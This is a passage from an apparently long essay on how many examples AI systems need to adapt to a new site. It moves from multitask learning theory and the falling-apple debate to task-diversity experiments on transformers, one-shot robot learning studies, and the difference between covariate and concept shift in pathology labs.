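The oven has one unknown number, but an inspector's judgement may depend on hundreds, and a system with no prior knowledge would need proportionally more examples to learn them. Three theoretical papers work out how much of this learning can be done at other sites.

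The oldest is by Baxter (2000), in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, who studied a learner that meets many related tasks and looks for features that help with all of them. In handwriting recognition, for example, a step that corrects small rotations of the image helps with every character. Let a be the number of examples that a task needs once the learner has the right features, and let b measure the complexity of the feature sets it has to choose among. If it learns k tasks together, it needs on the order of

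a + b/k

examples of each. Take a = 20 and b = 10,000, and ignore the constants. A site on its own then needs 10,020 examples, each of a hundred sites needs 120, and each of ten thousand sites needs 21. For one type of neural network, Baxter also proved a lower bound of the same form, so no method can do much better there. He describes an earlier experiment, with Peter Bartlett, in which a system learned a measure of similarity from 400 Japanese characters and then used it unchanged to learn 2,600 others.

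The small transformers that Garg and colleagues trained fit this pattern. They had already learned in training that every rule was linear, so they needed about 20 examples to learn a new rule, one for each unknown weight. The trillions of tokens in Patel's comparison likewise mostly contribute to b.

In *The Benefit of Multitask Representation Learning*, Maurer, Pontil and Romera-Paredes (2015) split a learner's error into two parts, one from learning the shared features and one from learning what is specific to each task. When the learner moves on to new tasks, the first part falls with more training tasks, but not with more examples of the same tasks. Even a million records from five factories may therefore not prepare the learner for a sixth that is unlike any of them.

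This seemed too pessimistic to Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, since in practice developers often succeed with a few training tasks and a great many examples of each. They found a condition under which all the examples count. Leaving out constants and logarithms, they proved that the extra error at a new site, compared with the best possible rule, is at most

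(1/ν) √((S + kU) / (kn)) + √(U/m)

Here S is the complexity of the shared part, U is the complexity of what each site adds, k is the number of training sites, n is the number of examples from each, and m is the number from the new site. ν measures the diversity of the training sites. It is large if together they exercise all the shared features and close to zero if they are nearly alike. With enough varied training data, the first term almost vanishes, and the new site needs only enough examples to learn what is specific to it, which has complexity U.

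In one of their worked cases, a system classifies inputs described by many measurements, of which only a few combinations matter. Suppose a factory records 1,000 measurements of each part, and every inspector judges parts by the same ten combinations of those measurements but weighs the ten differently. A system that learned one inspector's judgments from scratch, using m examples, would have an error of about √(1000/m), again ignoring constants. A system that already knew the ten combinations would have an error of about √(10/m), so it would reach the same accuracy with a hundredth of the examples. To learn the combinations, it would need at least ten training sites whose inspectors' weightings differ enough to reveal all ten.

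All three results assume that the sites share this structure. Baxter, and Maurer and colleagues, assume that old and new tasks are drawn at random from one common source. Tripuraneni and colleagues drop that assumption but require every site to have the same underlying features and the same mix of inputs. They leave relaxing the second requirement to future work, and real sites often violate it. For example, a children's hospital and a geriatric clinic see patients of different ages. If the new site depends on a feature that the training sites never exercised, more examples from that site shrink only the second term, because the procedure keeps the shared part fixed.

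Even under its assumptions, Baxter's guarantee applies only to the average across sites. If the best rule the learned features allow has an average error of 2 per cent, at most a tenth of sites can have an error of 20 per cent or more. That may reassure the system's developer, but it is less reassuring to a hospital that cannot tell whether it is one of those sites.

A learner can also miss structure that the sites do share. The newspaper article *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* ("Can AI achieve an Einstein-style scientific breakthrough?"; 张, 2026) describes an experiment by Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and his colleagues. They gave a model of orbital mechanics many simulated planetary systems, all of which obeyed Newton's law of gravity, but the model produced a different, incorrect law for each one. In the terms of the bound, it had put into U what belonged in S, so a new planetary system would have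 required far more observations than necessary.

### What greater intelligence changes

A more intelligent learner can get more out of each observation. A weak system reading a hospital's staff rota learns who works on Tuesday, while a stronger one might also infer which ward is short of nurses and which consultant covers for which. The stronger system can also choose better observations, as a later section describes, and it usually starts with a better prior because it has understood more of what it read. These advantages bring it closer to the minimum number of observations, but they don't change how much information each observation contains.

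The essay *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, by a pseudonymous computer scientist, illustrates the limit with a man who says he has three siblings, the first male and the second female. No intelligence, however great, can work out the third sibling's sex from this. His Facebook page might make it easy, because the photographs would supply the missing information.

The essay also argues that learners fall far short of what their data would allow because the computation is too hard. Its example is the travelling salesman problem, in which a list of cities and a map fully determine the shortest route through all of them. The essay claims that finding that route exactly for a couple of hundred cities would take longer than the lifespan of the universe, but this is true only of trying every route. In 2006 David Applegate, William Cook and colleagues found a route through 85,900 points and proved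 that no shorter one exists. The example therefore shows how intelligence can help when the data already determine the answer, since a better method may find that answer thousands of times faster without any more data.

Games are an extreme case of this. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero surpassed centuries of human experience at Go within days by playing against itself. *Limits to Learning*, an essay arguing that data limit intelligence, attributes this success to the virtually unlimited data from self-play and argues that it does not carry over to the wider world. The counting argument suggests a slightly different explanation. The program started with the complete rules of Go, so it had nothing to find out about the world and only had to compute what followed from them. A system can practise in a simulated hospital in the same way, but the simulation must first have the right 20 settings. If they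 are wrong, even a million simulated shifts would only prepare the system for a different hospital.

### Physics from a falling apple

The best-known claim about how little data a great intelligence would need comes from *That Alien Message* (Yudkowsky, 2008), a short story that makes an argument. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, imagines an Earth where one person in a thousand is as intelligent as Einstein. One night the stars begin to flicker, transmitting one bit per second, and stop after about four million bits. Over the following years, scientists work out that the bits form a picture of objects in a world with five spatial dimensions. As more pictures arrive, ten years apart, they infer the physics of that world and eventually outwit the beings who sent the pictures.

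Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used his evidence very inefficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading theory. He adds that it might guess the theory from a single frame that also showed a bent blade of grass.

He accepts the limits described above: each new bit can be expected to remove at most half of the remaining probability, and a bit unrelated to a question doesn't help answer it. But he argues that these limits are much further away than people imagine. The raw numbers support this. One uncompressed picture of 640 by 480 pixels holds more than seven million bits, while a computer program that states a theory of gravity might take a few thousand. If every bit in the picture were about gravity, one frame would be more than enough to identify the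 theory.

In a 2023 reply, *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?*, a computational physicist who writes as titotal grants that the first few frames reveal a lot. If the apple turns slightly, two frames may be enough to suggest a solid three-dimensional object, and a third can show that it accelerates. But the returns diminish fast, and the twenty-first frame adds hardly anything.

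The frames do not show why the apple accelerates. The camera may be on a spaceship that is speeding up, or the ground may pull on everything with a constant force. Newton's explanation, that masses attract each other, requires an enormous mass outside the picture. Two apples falling side by side seem to count against it, because they don't visibly approach each other. titotal calculates that two 100-gram apples half a metre apart would move about the width of an atom in ten seconds. The calculation leaves out the division by the apple's mass, so this figure is too small by a factor of about thirteen, but the correct distance is still only about a nanometre. A webcam pixel might cover a millimetre, and a light breeze would push an apple with billions of times more force than the other apple's gravity.

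The frames also cannot show how gravity changes with distance. Over a fall of one metre, the Earth's pull increases by about three parts in ten million if it follows the inverse square of the distance, and by about five if it follows the inverse cube. If each video measured the acceleration to within 1 per cent, it would take billions of videos to tell the two laws apart, by the formula for the oven, and any lens distortion would spoil them all. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects in a laboratory in the 1790s, but he needed lead balls of some 160 kilograms, a delicate balance and a housing that kept out the wind.

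General relativity is even harder to infer. For a falling apple, its predictions differ from Newton's by about one part in a billion. If both theories predict the same pixels, Bayes' rule does not change the odds between them. Three frames can make both theories more likely than a theory in which apples float, but they cannot favour Einstein over Newton. The evidence for Einstein's theory over Newton's came from a tiny drift in Mercury's orbit and from starlight bending around the sun during an eclipse.

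However, titotal argues against a stronger claim than Yudkowsky made. titotal takes him to mean that the superintelligence would consider Newton's law highly probable after three frames and general relativity fairly probable after one, but Yudkowsky wrote only that it would have thought of general relativity. That is plausible, because a mind that works through every simple set of equations would eventually reach Einstein's. It could do so without the webcam, though, because the theory would come from its prior, and the frames would add little evidence for it.

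Einstein also had few observations to go on. In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind argues that Einstein had too little data to reach his axioms by generalising, and must have leapt to them instead. Zahavy thinks language models are structurally incapable of this leap. The history gives Yudkowsky some support, since it shows that a learner with the right idea needs little evidence to test it, but it does not show what language models can or cannot do.

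Researchers have begun to test this by training models only on old texts. 张 reports that Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model on writing from before 1900, then described to it experiments that later led to quantum theory and relativity. It mostly failed, although it once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the idea of the photon. Because one person trained the model on such limited text, its results are little evidence about the strongest systems. In May 2026 an AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős, and Mullainathan considers the result real conceptual progress. But a mathematical problem comes with everything needed to solve it, as Go does, so this is evidence that AI can form new ideas but not that it can manage without observations.

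Yudkowsky's falling-apple argument relies on the laws of physics being simple, so that a mind that prefers simple theories will consider them early. That preference doesn't help an AI guess the hospital's 20 settings, because they are arbitrary. Somebody chose pounds over kilograms years ago, for example, for reasons that no longer matter. But unlike the mind in that argument, the AI has already read the physics, the medicine and probably the software manual when it arrives. It lacks only the 20 bits that specify the settings, which a colleague could write down in a short note.

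## What earlier training must have covered

Twenty yes-or-no answers can identify the hospital's settings, but only if the learner can use them. A model acquires that ability in training, and the ability may work only for hospitals like those it was trained on. How fast the model adapts to a new site therefore depends on the variety of its training as well as the amount.

### A threshold in the number of tasks

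Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, measured this with small transformers like those of Garg and colleagues. Each task was a hidden rule with eight weights, and each answer was the sum of eight inputs multiplied by those weights, plus noise. The researchers drew a fixed set of rules and trained a transformer on 128 million sequences that each followed one rule from the set. They then gave it up to 16 examples of a rule from outside the set.

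A transformer can do well in training by either of two methods. It can store the training rules and average them, giving more weight to those that fit the examples:

ŵ = Σ pᵢwᵢ, with pᵢ proportional to exp(−Eᵢ / 2σ²)

Here wᵢ is a stored rule, Eᵢ is the sum of its squared errors on the examples, and σ² is the variance of the noise. No method does better on the training rules, because the right rule is always in the set. The other method is ridge regression, which fits a rule from the examples and does not need that rule to have appeared in training.

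A case with one weight shows how much the two can differ. Suppose the weight was always either 1 or 3 in the training rules, and the true weight at the new site is 2.4. Every example has an input of 1 and an answer of 2.4, and σ² is 0.25, as in the experiments.

| Examples seen | Estimate from averaging stored rules | Estimate from ridge regression |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.92 | 1.92 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 2.22 |
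| 16 | 3.00 | 2.36 |

The averaging method soon settles on the nearest rule available to it, and further examples do not change its estimate. Ridge regression starts about as far from the true rule but keeps getting closer with more examples.

With up to about 64 training rules, the transformers behaved like the averaging method, performing as well as possible on those rules and badly on new ones. As Raventós and colleagues added rules, the transformers shifted towards ridge regression. With tens of thousands of rules, they matched it on rules that were not in their training, even though averaging would have given a lower training error. The account by Xie and colleagues, in which a model selects among tasks learned in training, therefore fits the transformers trained on few rules but does not explain those trained on many.

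The experiment also tested variety separately from quantity, by training on more sequences without adding rules. Above a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 rules, the extra training made the transformers better at new rules. Below it, the same extra training made them rely more on the rules from training and get worse at new ones. This harm goes beyond what Maurer and colleagues had warned of, which was that a million records from five factories may not help at a sixth.

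The threshold rose roughly in proportion to the number of weights in a rule, from about 16,000 rules for eight weights to about 65,000 for 32. The number of possible rules grows much faster, at an exponential rate. Larger models did not lower the threshold. Among the smaller transformers, adding capacity raised it, possibly because a larger network has more room to memorise.

Later work tested what kind of variety matters. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) treats each rule as a point on a sphere. The training rules came from a cap around one pole and the test rules from around the opposite pole. Transformers could handle the test rules only if the cap reached about 120 degrees from its pole. On a globe, a cap of that size around the North Pole would reach 30 degrees south and cover three quarters of the surface. With a narrower cap, the transformers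 learned a specialised method that failed outside it. A model trained on records from ten thousand very similar hospitals could likewise learn a method that fails at hospitals unlike them.

*The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) is more encouraging. It studies training tasks that fall into groups, each of which varies in only a few ways, and proves that enough variety of this kind lets a model handle tasks that had no chance of appearing in training. The model first learns what the groups have in common, then learns their differences much faster. In the factory example, a model trained on some inspectors who care about depth and position, and others who care about position and customer, could handle an inspector who cares about all three, even though no such inspector was in its training data.

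According to *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025), a threshold also appears when the training tasks are unevenly spread, and its position does not depend on which tasks the model is later given. But the model's performance on those later tasks still depends on how closely they match the training tasks.

In all of these experiments, researchers could count the rules. Raventós and colleagues concede that it is unclear how to divide a large text collection into tasks, so nobody can tell whether a language model's training data included enough kinds of hospital rota to pass the threshold. This is somewhat easier to study in robots, because their developers collect or generate most of the training data themselves and can search it for a particular task.

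### Learning a physical task from one demonstration

To teach a robot a new task, a company usually has a person steer it through the task many times, which is called *teleoperation*, and then fine-tunes a model on the recordings. In August 2026, two companies showed models that could start from a single demonstration.

Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* describes a model that had been in training for more than eight months on recordings of physical work in homes, warehouses and factories. Its context can hold 30 seconds of experience. An engineer puts one demonstration in the context, which a person usually records with a pair of handheld grippers, and the robot attempts the task immediately. On ten short tasks, such as opening a jar or taking money out of a wallet, it succeeded 59 per cent of the time on average after one demonstration of 3 to 12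 seconds.

Generalist also fine-tuned the model very lightly. Ten gradient steps on five minutes of data per task, or about 50 demonstrations, raised the average to 83 per cent. A single step on one minute of data gave 66.5 per cent on one task. Ten steps changed the weights by less than 0.15 per cent, so the company thinks they mostly rearranged knowledge the model already had, which it compares to "reminding the model of something it nearly knows".

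If that is right, how quickly the model learns a task depends heavily on how close its earlier training came to that task. Generalist did not design the training data to include the ten tasks, but it also chose them without checking what the data contained, so the model may have already trained on something similar to some of them. The company says skills learned in context are more brittle than fine-tuned ones, although they survive some disturbances.

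Skild AI, a robotics company, tested unfamiliar tasks more directly. Its *Introducing S1* describes a model that is shown one video of a person doing a task and then does the task with a robot's arms. The tasks last up to ten minutes and include potting a plant and cooking pancakes. S1 scored 66 per cent on tasks absent from its training, while a model with the same data, computing power and general design scored 9 per cent when given a written instruction instead of a video.

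Skild scored each step separately and averaged the results, so these percentages are not the share of whole tasks that S1 finished. When the robot failed a step, a person intervened so that it could attempt the next one. If failures were independent, a robot that managed 66 per cent of steps would complete a ten-step task without help only 1.6 per cent of the time. They are probably not independent, since S1 often retries a failed step and Skild shows it working through whole tasks. S1's 66 per cent still can't be compared with GEN-1.5's 59 per cent, which is for complete but much shorter tasks.

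In the comparison with written instructions, S1 leads partly because video gives it more information about the task. A ten-minute video shows the order of the steps, the tools and how a hand holds them, while a sentence such as "pot the plant" leaves most of this out. But S1's ability to use that information depended on the amount of training. With 1,000 hours of training data, the video model was worse than the language model even on familiar tasks, at 43 against 53 per cent. Its large lead on unfamiliar tasks appeared as Skild increased the data to 100,000 hours.

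Skild also estimated that the language model needed fine-tuning on about 380 teleoperated demonstrations of new tasks to match the 66 per cent S1 scored from one video. With 2,000 demonstrations, the most Skild used, the fine-tuned model reached 86 per cent. One video may be enough to begin at a site that can use a robot with a person standing by, but a site that needs a higher score than S1's still has a reason to collect hundreds of demonstrations. *HOST* (2026), a paper on teaching robots from one human video, likewise found that earlier methods of this kind did substantially worse than fine-tuning for the task.

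Deepak Pathak, Skild's chief executive, told Brianna Wessling for *Skild AI unveils S1 flagship robot foundation model* (2026) that after a robot running S1 flipped a pancake, staff searched millions of hours of data for flipping of any kind and found none. That is good evidence that S1 had not just stored the movement. But it had been trained on a great deal of grasping, lifting and turning, and Skild attributes its success on long tasks partly to combining familiar movements in new orders. Pathak also said the technology was "not quite" ready for people's homes.

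### How different can the new place be?

Skild came closest to testing a familiar task in a new place, which is different from testing a new task in a familiar laboratory. It used five levels of change to the scene.

| Level | What changes |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing: the same objects stand in the same places |
| 2 | Every object moves by 15 cm and turns by 30 degrees |
| 3 | Every object moves by 30 cm and turns by 45 degrees |
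| 4 | Different objects with the same uses replace all the originals, and heights shift by about 15 cm |
| 5 | The new placement forces the robot to do half its actions with the opposite arm |

Skild used the levels twice, first to measure how performance changed as scenes became less like those in training. The task was one that S1 knew from a narrow set of scenes. The language model handled small changes but failed once the task needed new movements. At level 5, its performance fell up to three times as much as S1's. Skild attributes S1's smaller drop to the video, which can show it a plan suited to the new scene.

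It then tested how S1 handled scenes that differed from the video, with the training conditions unchanged. S1 tolerated objects being moved or even replaced. Its performance dropped sharply only at level 5, where following the video's plan would have meant using the wrong arm.

Most differences between two kitchens resemble levels 2 to 4. For example, the mugs may be on another shelf, the kettle may be a different make, and the counter may be a little higher. On this evidence, a robot could learn to make tea from a video filmed in one kitchen and then make it in the other. But if the second kitchen's kettle is in a cupboard whose door swings shut, the robot has to hold the door with one hand and lift the kettle with the other, a plan the video doesn't show.

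The second kitchen may still need little extra work, because somebody can film a new video there. When Skild taught S1 to pot a plant, the robot started work 11 minutes after staff began recording. One new demonstration is then enough to handle such a difference, provided someone notices that the old one no longer fits. Nobody would film a new video for every home in advance, so the robot or its owner would have to recognise the problem, preferably before it causes an accident.

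The five levels cover only some of the changes between sites. They vary the objects and their positions, but not what counts as a finished job, who else is in the room or what the robot may touch. *Entangle* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives further examples of changes that a model can absorb. Its robot watched a person sweep a block into a dustpan with a brush, then swept a different block into a cardboard box with a banana. The paper presents these changes as individual cases, without success rates.

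### Bodies the model has never controlled

The widest training so far has varied the robot's own body. A leg that is longer, heavier or broken changes the effect of every command, much as a new site might. *LocoFormer* (Liu, Pathak and Agarwal, 2025) trained one model to control walking in about 100,000 simulated robots. A program generated them at random with two or four legs, sometimes with wheels, and with widely varying joints, masses and motors. None was a copy of a robot on the market.

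The researchers then tested the model in simulation on ten real robot designs. The model received no description of the robot's body and had to infer its design from how the body responded. The score was the share of the distance to a randomly chosen goal that the robot covered.

| Controller | Average score |
|---|---|
| LocoFormer, from its first step | 0.96 |
| LocoFormer, after 5 seconds of practice | 0.98 |
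| Separate specialist for each robot | 0.99 |
| Model with a description of the body but a short memory | 0.78 |

Practice had little room to raise the average score, but one robot was harder than the rest. On a two-legged robot without ankle joints, five seconds of practice raised the score from 0.87 to 0.96. The model with a short memory scored 0.07 on that robot, even though it had a description of the body. In this case, recent experience helped more than the description, but only if the model could remember it.

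LocoFormer also adapted to damage to physical robots. When the researchers locked one knee of a four-legged robot, it learned within two or three seconds to walk on the other three legs, although no three-legged robot had appeared in training. After they removed its lower legs, it took seven or eight seconds to learn to walk on the stumps. A robot balancing on two legs fell on its first attempt, kept the record of the fall in its context, and walked steadily by the third.

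Training took 500 times as much computing as training one specialist. Spread over 100,000 bodies, that is about 0.005 days of computing per body instead of one day. Baxter described the same saving, in which many tasks share the work of learning what they have in common.

But Liu and colleagues could use a program to generate new robot bodies because physics describes how legs and motors behave. They still had to design the range of variation by hand, and they warn that this could be hard in other fields. It would be much harder for hospitals. A developer can generate random combinations of known software settings, but a program that generates hospitals will leave out any variation its designers didn't know about. The model coped with a three-legged robot, which is encouraging because its designers had left that change out of training. But that change obeyed the same physics as the others,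 while a hospital's odd rule about discharge forms may have nothing in common with anything in training.

### Making the example matter

Variety in training also prevents a model from succeeding without looking at its examples. If every picture of a sink in the training data comes with a demonstration of washing up, a model can learn to wash up whenever it sees a sink. It will then ignore a video that shows someone filling a vase.

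Xiang and colleagues designed their training to block this shortcut. They collected about 21,000 pairs of videos covering 635 tasks, each showing a robot and a person doing the same thing at the same pace. They also trained the model to distinguish the robot movements that matched its video from other ways of doing the same task. On six unfamiliar tasks, the robot averaged 83.5 out of 100, scored on both following the demonstrated procedure and reaching the goal. When the researchers instead paired each robot recording with a video of another attempt at the same task, the average fell to 41.3. The model still picked up the general goal of arranging blocks, but its score for wringing a towel fell from 76 to 7.

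They also varied the amount of training data. The robot scored zero without any paired videos, averaged 40.8 with a tenth of them, and reached 83.5 with all of them. It needed only 10 to 25 per cent of the pairs to learn the goal, such as the right order of blocks, but 50 to 100 per cent to copy a two-handed movement or a particular route. The test does not separate variety from quantity, because a larger share of the videos contains more of both. But it suggests that a robot may need much less training to understand the task at a new site than to carry it out.

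A model can pass some tests of adaptation without adapting. In simulation, a version with no video put bread in a basket 93 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the version with a video, because the scene made the goal obvious. When the task was to stack three blocks, the version without a video succeeded only 2 per cent of the time, against 70 per cent for the version with one. A company that wants to know whether a robot learns from its staff should therefore test it on a task whose goal is not obvious from the surroundings.

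Training also has to include experiences as long as those the model will need to learn from. Jiang, Chebotar and colleagues (2026), in *RoboTTT*, built a robot model with a long memory of an unusual kind. It contains small networks whose weights keep changing while the robot works. At each moment t, the software updates these *fast weights* W by one step of gradient descent:

Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ − η∇‖f(Kₜ) − Vₜ‖²

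Here f is the small network with its current weights, η is the step size, and K and V are a key and a value computed from what the robot sees and does, as in attention. The update trains the small network to output the value when given the key, so its weights store a compressed record of recent experience. The model's other weights stay fixed, and the fast weights return to their starting values before each new run. The method therefore falls between in-context learning and fine-tuning.

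Jiang and colleagues tested it on assembling toy electrical circuits, which came in 80 configurations. They trained the model on 20 and then showed it one video of a person building a configuration outside those 20. The robot built the circuit correctly in 6 of 10 attempts. A competing model with a simpler kind of memory failed every time, often picking up the wrong parts or using them in the wrong order. With only ten attempts, the 95 per cent interval for the success rate runs from 26 to 88 per cent. The new circuits were also variations on a task the model had trained on, so this is evidence of adapting within a familiar range.

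Longer training sequences helped too. Across three assembly tasks, the average score rose from 44 to 72 per cent when the sequences in the first stage of training were lengthened from about half a minute to over four minutes. A robot that will learn from its own errors at a new site also benefits from having seen errors and recoveries in training. The researchers gave the model recordings in which a person corrected the robot's mistakes, keeping each mistake in the context but training it to imitate only the correction. This raised its score on one task by 36 per cent. Fine-tuning their two long-memory models on the corrections alone produced an average gain of 13 per cent.

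### Estimating the gap before deployment

A site owner would like to know in advance whether a model's training has covered the site. Poor performance on the first day doesn't settle this, because the problem might disappear after five demonstrations or persist after five hundred. *FlowEval* (Zhang, Yakunin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test that needs a small set of successful demonstrations from the site and no further training.

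FlowEval applies to robot models that use *flow matching*. Such a model starts with random numbers and adjusts them in several steps until they form an action. FlowEval gives the model a moment from a demonstration and compares the direction of its first adjustment with the direction that leads to the demonstrator's action. If the two agree closely, the model already tends towards something like the right behaviour.

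Across four families of models, the scores separated settings that had been in a model's training from settings that had not. Scores for single demonstrations were noisy, but the groups differed clearly. Zhang and colleagues then fine-tuned two models on 17 simulated kitchen tasks, with 50, 150 or 500 demonstrations of each, and fitted the formula

R = β₀ + β₁L + β₂m + β₃Lm

R is the success rate after fine-tuning, L is the logarithm of the number of demonstrations, and m is the FlowEval score before fine-tuning. L and m are measured as differences from their averages. The last term shows whether the benefit of extra demonstrations depends on m. The benefit did depend on m for both models, though for one only between 50 and 150 demonstrations, because its training often collapsed with 500. The researchers found no such relationship for models whose training had already included these kitchens.

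An owner can currently use FlowEval to detect that a site is unfamiliar and to get a rough idea of how much further data would help, but not to calculate that the site needs, say, 200 more demonstrations. Zhang and colleagues leave such calibrated estimates to future work. They also found that when a robot's controls differ from those in training, a better score does not necessarily mean a better result after fine-tuning.

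### Does a learning algorithm carry over better than a trained network?

Much of this is less important if Forethought is right that learning algorithms generalise very well. Forethought accepts that trained networks generalise badly, since a network trained on chess cannot play Go. But AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, used one algorithm to master both games. Engineers designed the transformer for text, and it also works for images, sound and robot control. Evolution shaped human learning for life on the savanna, and people use it to study string theory. Forethought concludes that if AI systems designed a better learning algorithm inside a data centre, it would very probably work on real jobs too.

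In-context learning is hard to place in this argument because it is a learning algorithm that exists only inside a trained network, and training determines what it can learn. Forethought lists it among the routes to efficient learning, so it matters whether the argument applies to it as a learning algorithm or as a product of training.

Forethought's examples support treating advanced AI as a trained network, because only the algorithm or architecture carried over, and each new domain needed its own training data. AlphaZero's algorithm moved from chess to Go, but the program still had to play millions of games of Go from scratch. The transformer likewise needed a new collection of images before it could recognise any. A model that learns in context is fast because it skips this second round of training, so it has to rely on what it learned in the first.

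Some models learn a procedure that barely works beyond their training tasks. Xu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models Are Surprisingly Effective In-Context Robot Learners*, tested three models designed to learn from demonstrations. They trained the models on seven goals in a simulated scene, then demonstrated three new ones, such as opening a drawer or placing a bowl on a plate. The models succeeded in 86 to 90 per cent of attempts at the training goals, but in at most 4.4 per cent of attempts at the new ones. In 87 of 180 attempts at the new goals, the best of the three completed a training goal instead, much as the small transformers that had learned too few rules fell back on those rules.

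The same paper contains the best case for the other answer. Xu and colleagues used a model that had learned to fill in tables. Given rows of numbers with a known answer in each, it predicts the answer for a new row. They turned every moment of a robot demonstration into a row, with numbers for the camera images and the robot's position as inputs and the robot's next eight moves as the answer. At each point in a new attempt, the model predicted the next moves from these rows. It had not been trained on robots, and its weights did not change.

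With one demonstration, the table model succeeded in 62.7 per cent of attempts on three groups of unfamiliar household tasks, compared with 27.2 per cent for the best of the three models trained to learn from robot demonstrations. With five demonstrations, the table model succeeded in 81.3 per cent. On the three new goals, it succeeded 75.6 per cent of the time and never carried out one of the other goals by mistake. Without further training, it had applied its procedure for learning from examples in tables to robot arms, much as Forethought would predict. All the tests were in simulation, and the model needed most of a second to predict each group of moves.

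To test whether the general procedure was responsible, the researchers replaced the table model with simpler methods that used the same rows. Copying the moves from the most similar moments succeeded 40.1 per cent of the time, a linear formula 16.8 per cent, and a method based on decision trees 2.2 per cent. The table model's training therefore contributed a lot.

But another network, which its developers had trained on a large collection of pictures, turned the camera images into numbers. If those numbers had left out the bowl's position, no way of combining the rows could have put the bowl on the plate. When Xu and colleagues tried five different networks for this step, average success ranged from 52.5 to 64.5 per cent.

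Both halves of Forethought's argument therefore apply, but to different parts of the system. A model's procedure for combining examples can transfer very widely if its training was varied enough, even if that variety came from other fields. The features it uses to represent a site transfer less reliably, because they have to capture whatever is different about that site. A model that handles text well and has trained on many kinds of rules may therefore learn an unfamiliar rota from a few examples but still learn little from the recordings of tapped parts.

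Forethought expects in-context learning to improve massively during an intelligence explosion, especially if models can build up a record of internal states instead of words, so its forecast does not rest on current models. It also sensibly proposes finding algorithms that transfer by developing them on some digital tasks and testing them on others that look quite different, such as World of Warcraft, specialist accounting software and old government computer systems, along with a few real-world tasks.

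Developers can apply the same principle to sites by keeping whole hospitals out of training and testing the model on them. If they instead set aside a random tenth of the records from every hospital, a model that had memorised each hospital's habits would pass. Even a test on unseen hospitals covers only the kinds of difference found in the collection. If all the hospitals in it use electronic records, the test cannot show how the model would handle one that keeps its drug charts on paper.

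## When the same picture has a different right answer

In his December 2025 essay, Patel describes a dinner with an AI researcher and a biologist who expected AI progress to be slow. When they asked her what AI would struggle with, she said that her recent work had included looking at slides and deciding whether a dot is a macrophage (an immune cell that swallows microbes and debris) or only looks like one. The researcher replied that image classification is a textbook deep learning problem and that they could easily train a model for it.

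Patel accepts that they could, but he thinks a separate training pipeline would not be worth building for a small local task like this. He argues that human workers are valuable because nobody has to build a pipeline to train them. An AI that replaced them would have to learn from a colleague's explanation or from its own experience.

Singhal (2025), in *Evaluating Cell Type Inference in Vision Language Models Under Varying Visual Context*, notes that the best pathology classifiers need thousands of labelled examples and costly retraining. Whether a laboratory needs such a classifier depends on how it differs from other laboratories. Its slides may look unusual because of its stain, scanner or patients, but the correct label for each cell, such as "macrophage", stays the same. Or its slides may look like everyone else's, but its staff want a different answer for some of them. In that case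 the laboratory has its own *local standard*, a rule for what counts as right.

### Changed inputs and changed answers

Let X be the input, here a picture of a cell, and Y the right answer. P(X) describes how often each kind of picture occurs at a site, and P(Y|X) gives the probability of each answer for a given picture. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, uses the standard names covariate shift, where P(X) changes but P(Y|X) stays the same, and concept shift, where P(Y|X) changes.

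The biologist's question is mostly of the first kind. A dot either is a macrophage or isn't, and a laboratory can often check with a stain that binds to proteins typical of these cells. Experts agree well when they use such a stain. In *Smoking status and anti-inflammatory macrophages in bronchoalveolar lavage and induced sputum* (2011), two researchers independently counted macrophages with and without one marker protein, and their counts had intraclass correlations of 0.93 to 0.97, where 1 is perfect agreement.

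The second kind would arise if two laboratories counted "activated" macrophages using different cut-offs. Software gives each cell a score between 0 and 1 for how strongly it has taken up a stain. Laboratory A counts cells that score above 0.4, and laboratory B counts cells that score above 0.6. They use the same equipment and see similar patients, so P(X) is identical. A system trained at A then receives a thousand unlabelled pictures from B. Those pictures are equally probable whether B's cut-off is 0.4 or 0.6, so by Bayes' rule they don't change the odds between the two. This would still be true with a million pictures or a far more intelligent system.

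Unlabelled pictures do help at a laboratory C that shares A's cut-off but has a weaker stain, which lowers every score by 0.1. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, the average of a thousand of them is accurate to about 0.01, so the system can measure the drop and add 0.1 back. This correction assumes that C's patients resemble A's. If C's stain is normal but its patients are healthier, the average also falls, and the correction would misclassify healthy cells as activated. Zhao warns more generally that a method that makes two sites look alike can discard information that bears on the answer. A slide of standard control tissue, stained at both laboratories, would show whether the stain or the patients caused the drop.

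Zhao also presents a bound, which Shai Ben-David and colleagues published in 2010, that keeps the two differences apart:

error at the new site ≤ error at the old site + D/2 + λ

D measures how well the type of classifier in use can distinguish the two sites' inputs. λ is the smallest error, summed over the two sites, that any single classifier of that type can achieve. For laboratories A and B, D is zero. If scores are spread evenly, a fifth of all cells fall between 0.4 and 0.6, and the right answer for each of these cells at A is the opposite of the right answer at B. Any single rule is therefore wrong about each of them at one laboratory or the other, which makes λ 0.2. A's rule is perfect at A and wrong about 20 per cent of cells at B, the most the bound allows. Unlabelled pictures can help a system reduce D but not λ.

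The staff can find out which difference they have by sending the same slides to both laboratories. If the answers differ, either the laboratories use different standards or the experts are inconsistent, which is a separate problem.

### What a cut-off costs to learn

A system that can choose its queries learns B's cut-off quickly. The first query is whether a cell that scores 0.5 counts. If it doesn't, the next query is about 0.75, and each answer halves the remaining range. After seven answers the range is 1/128 wide, which is less than 0.01.

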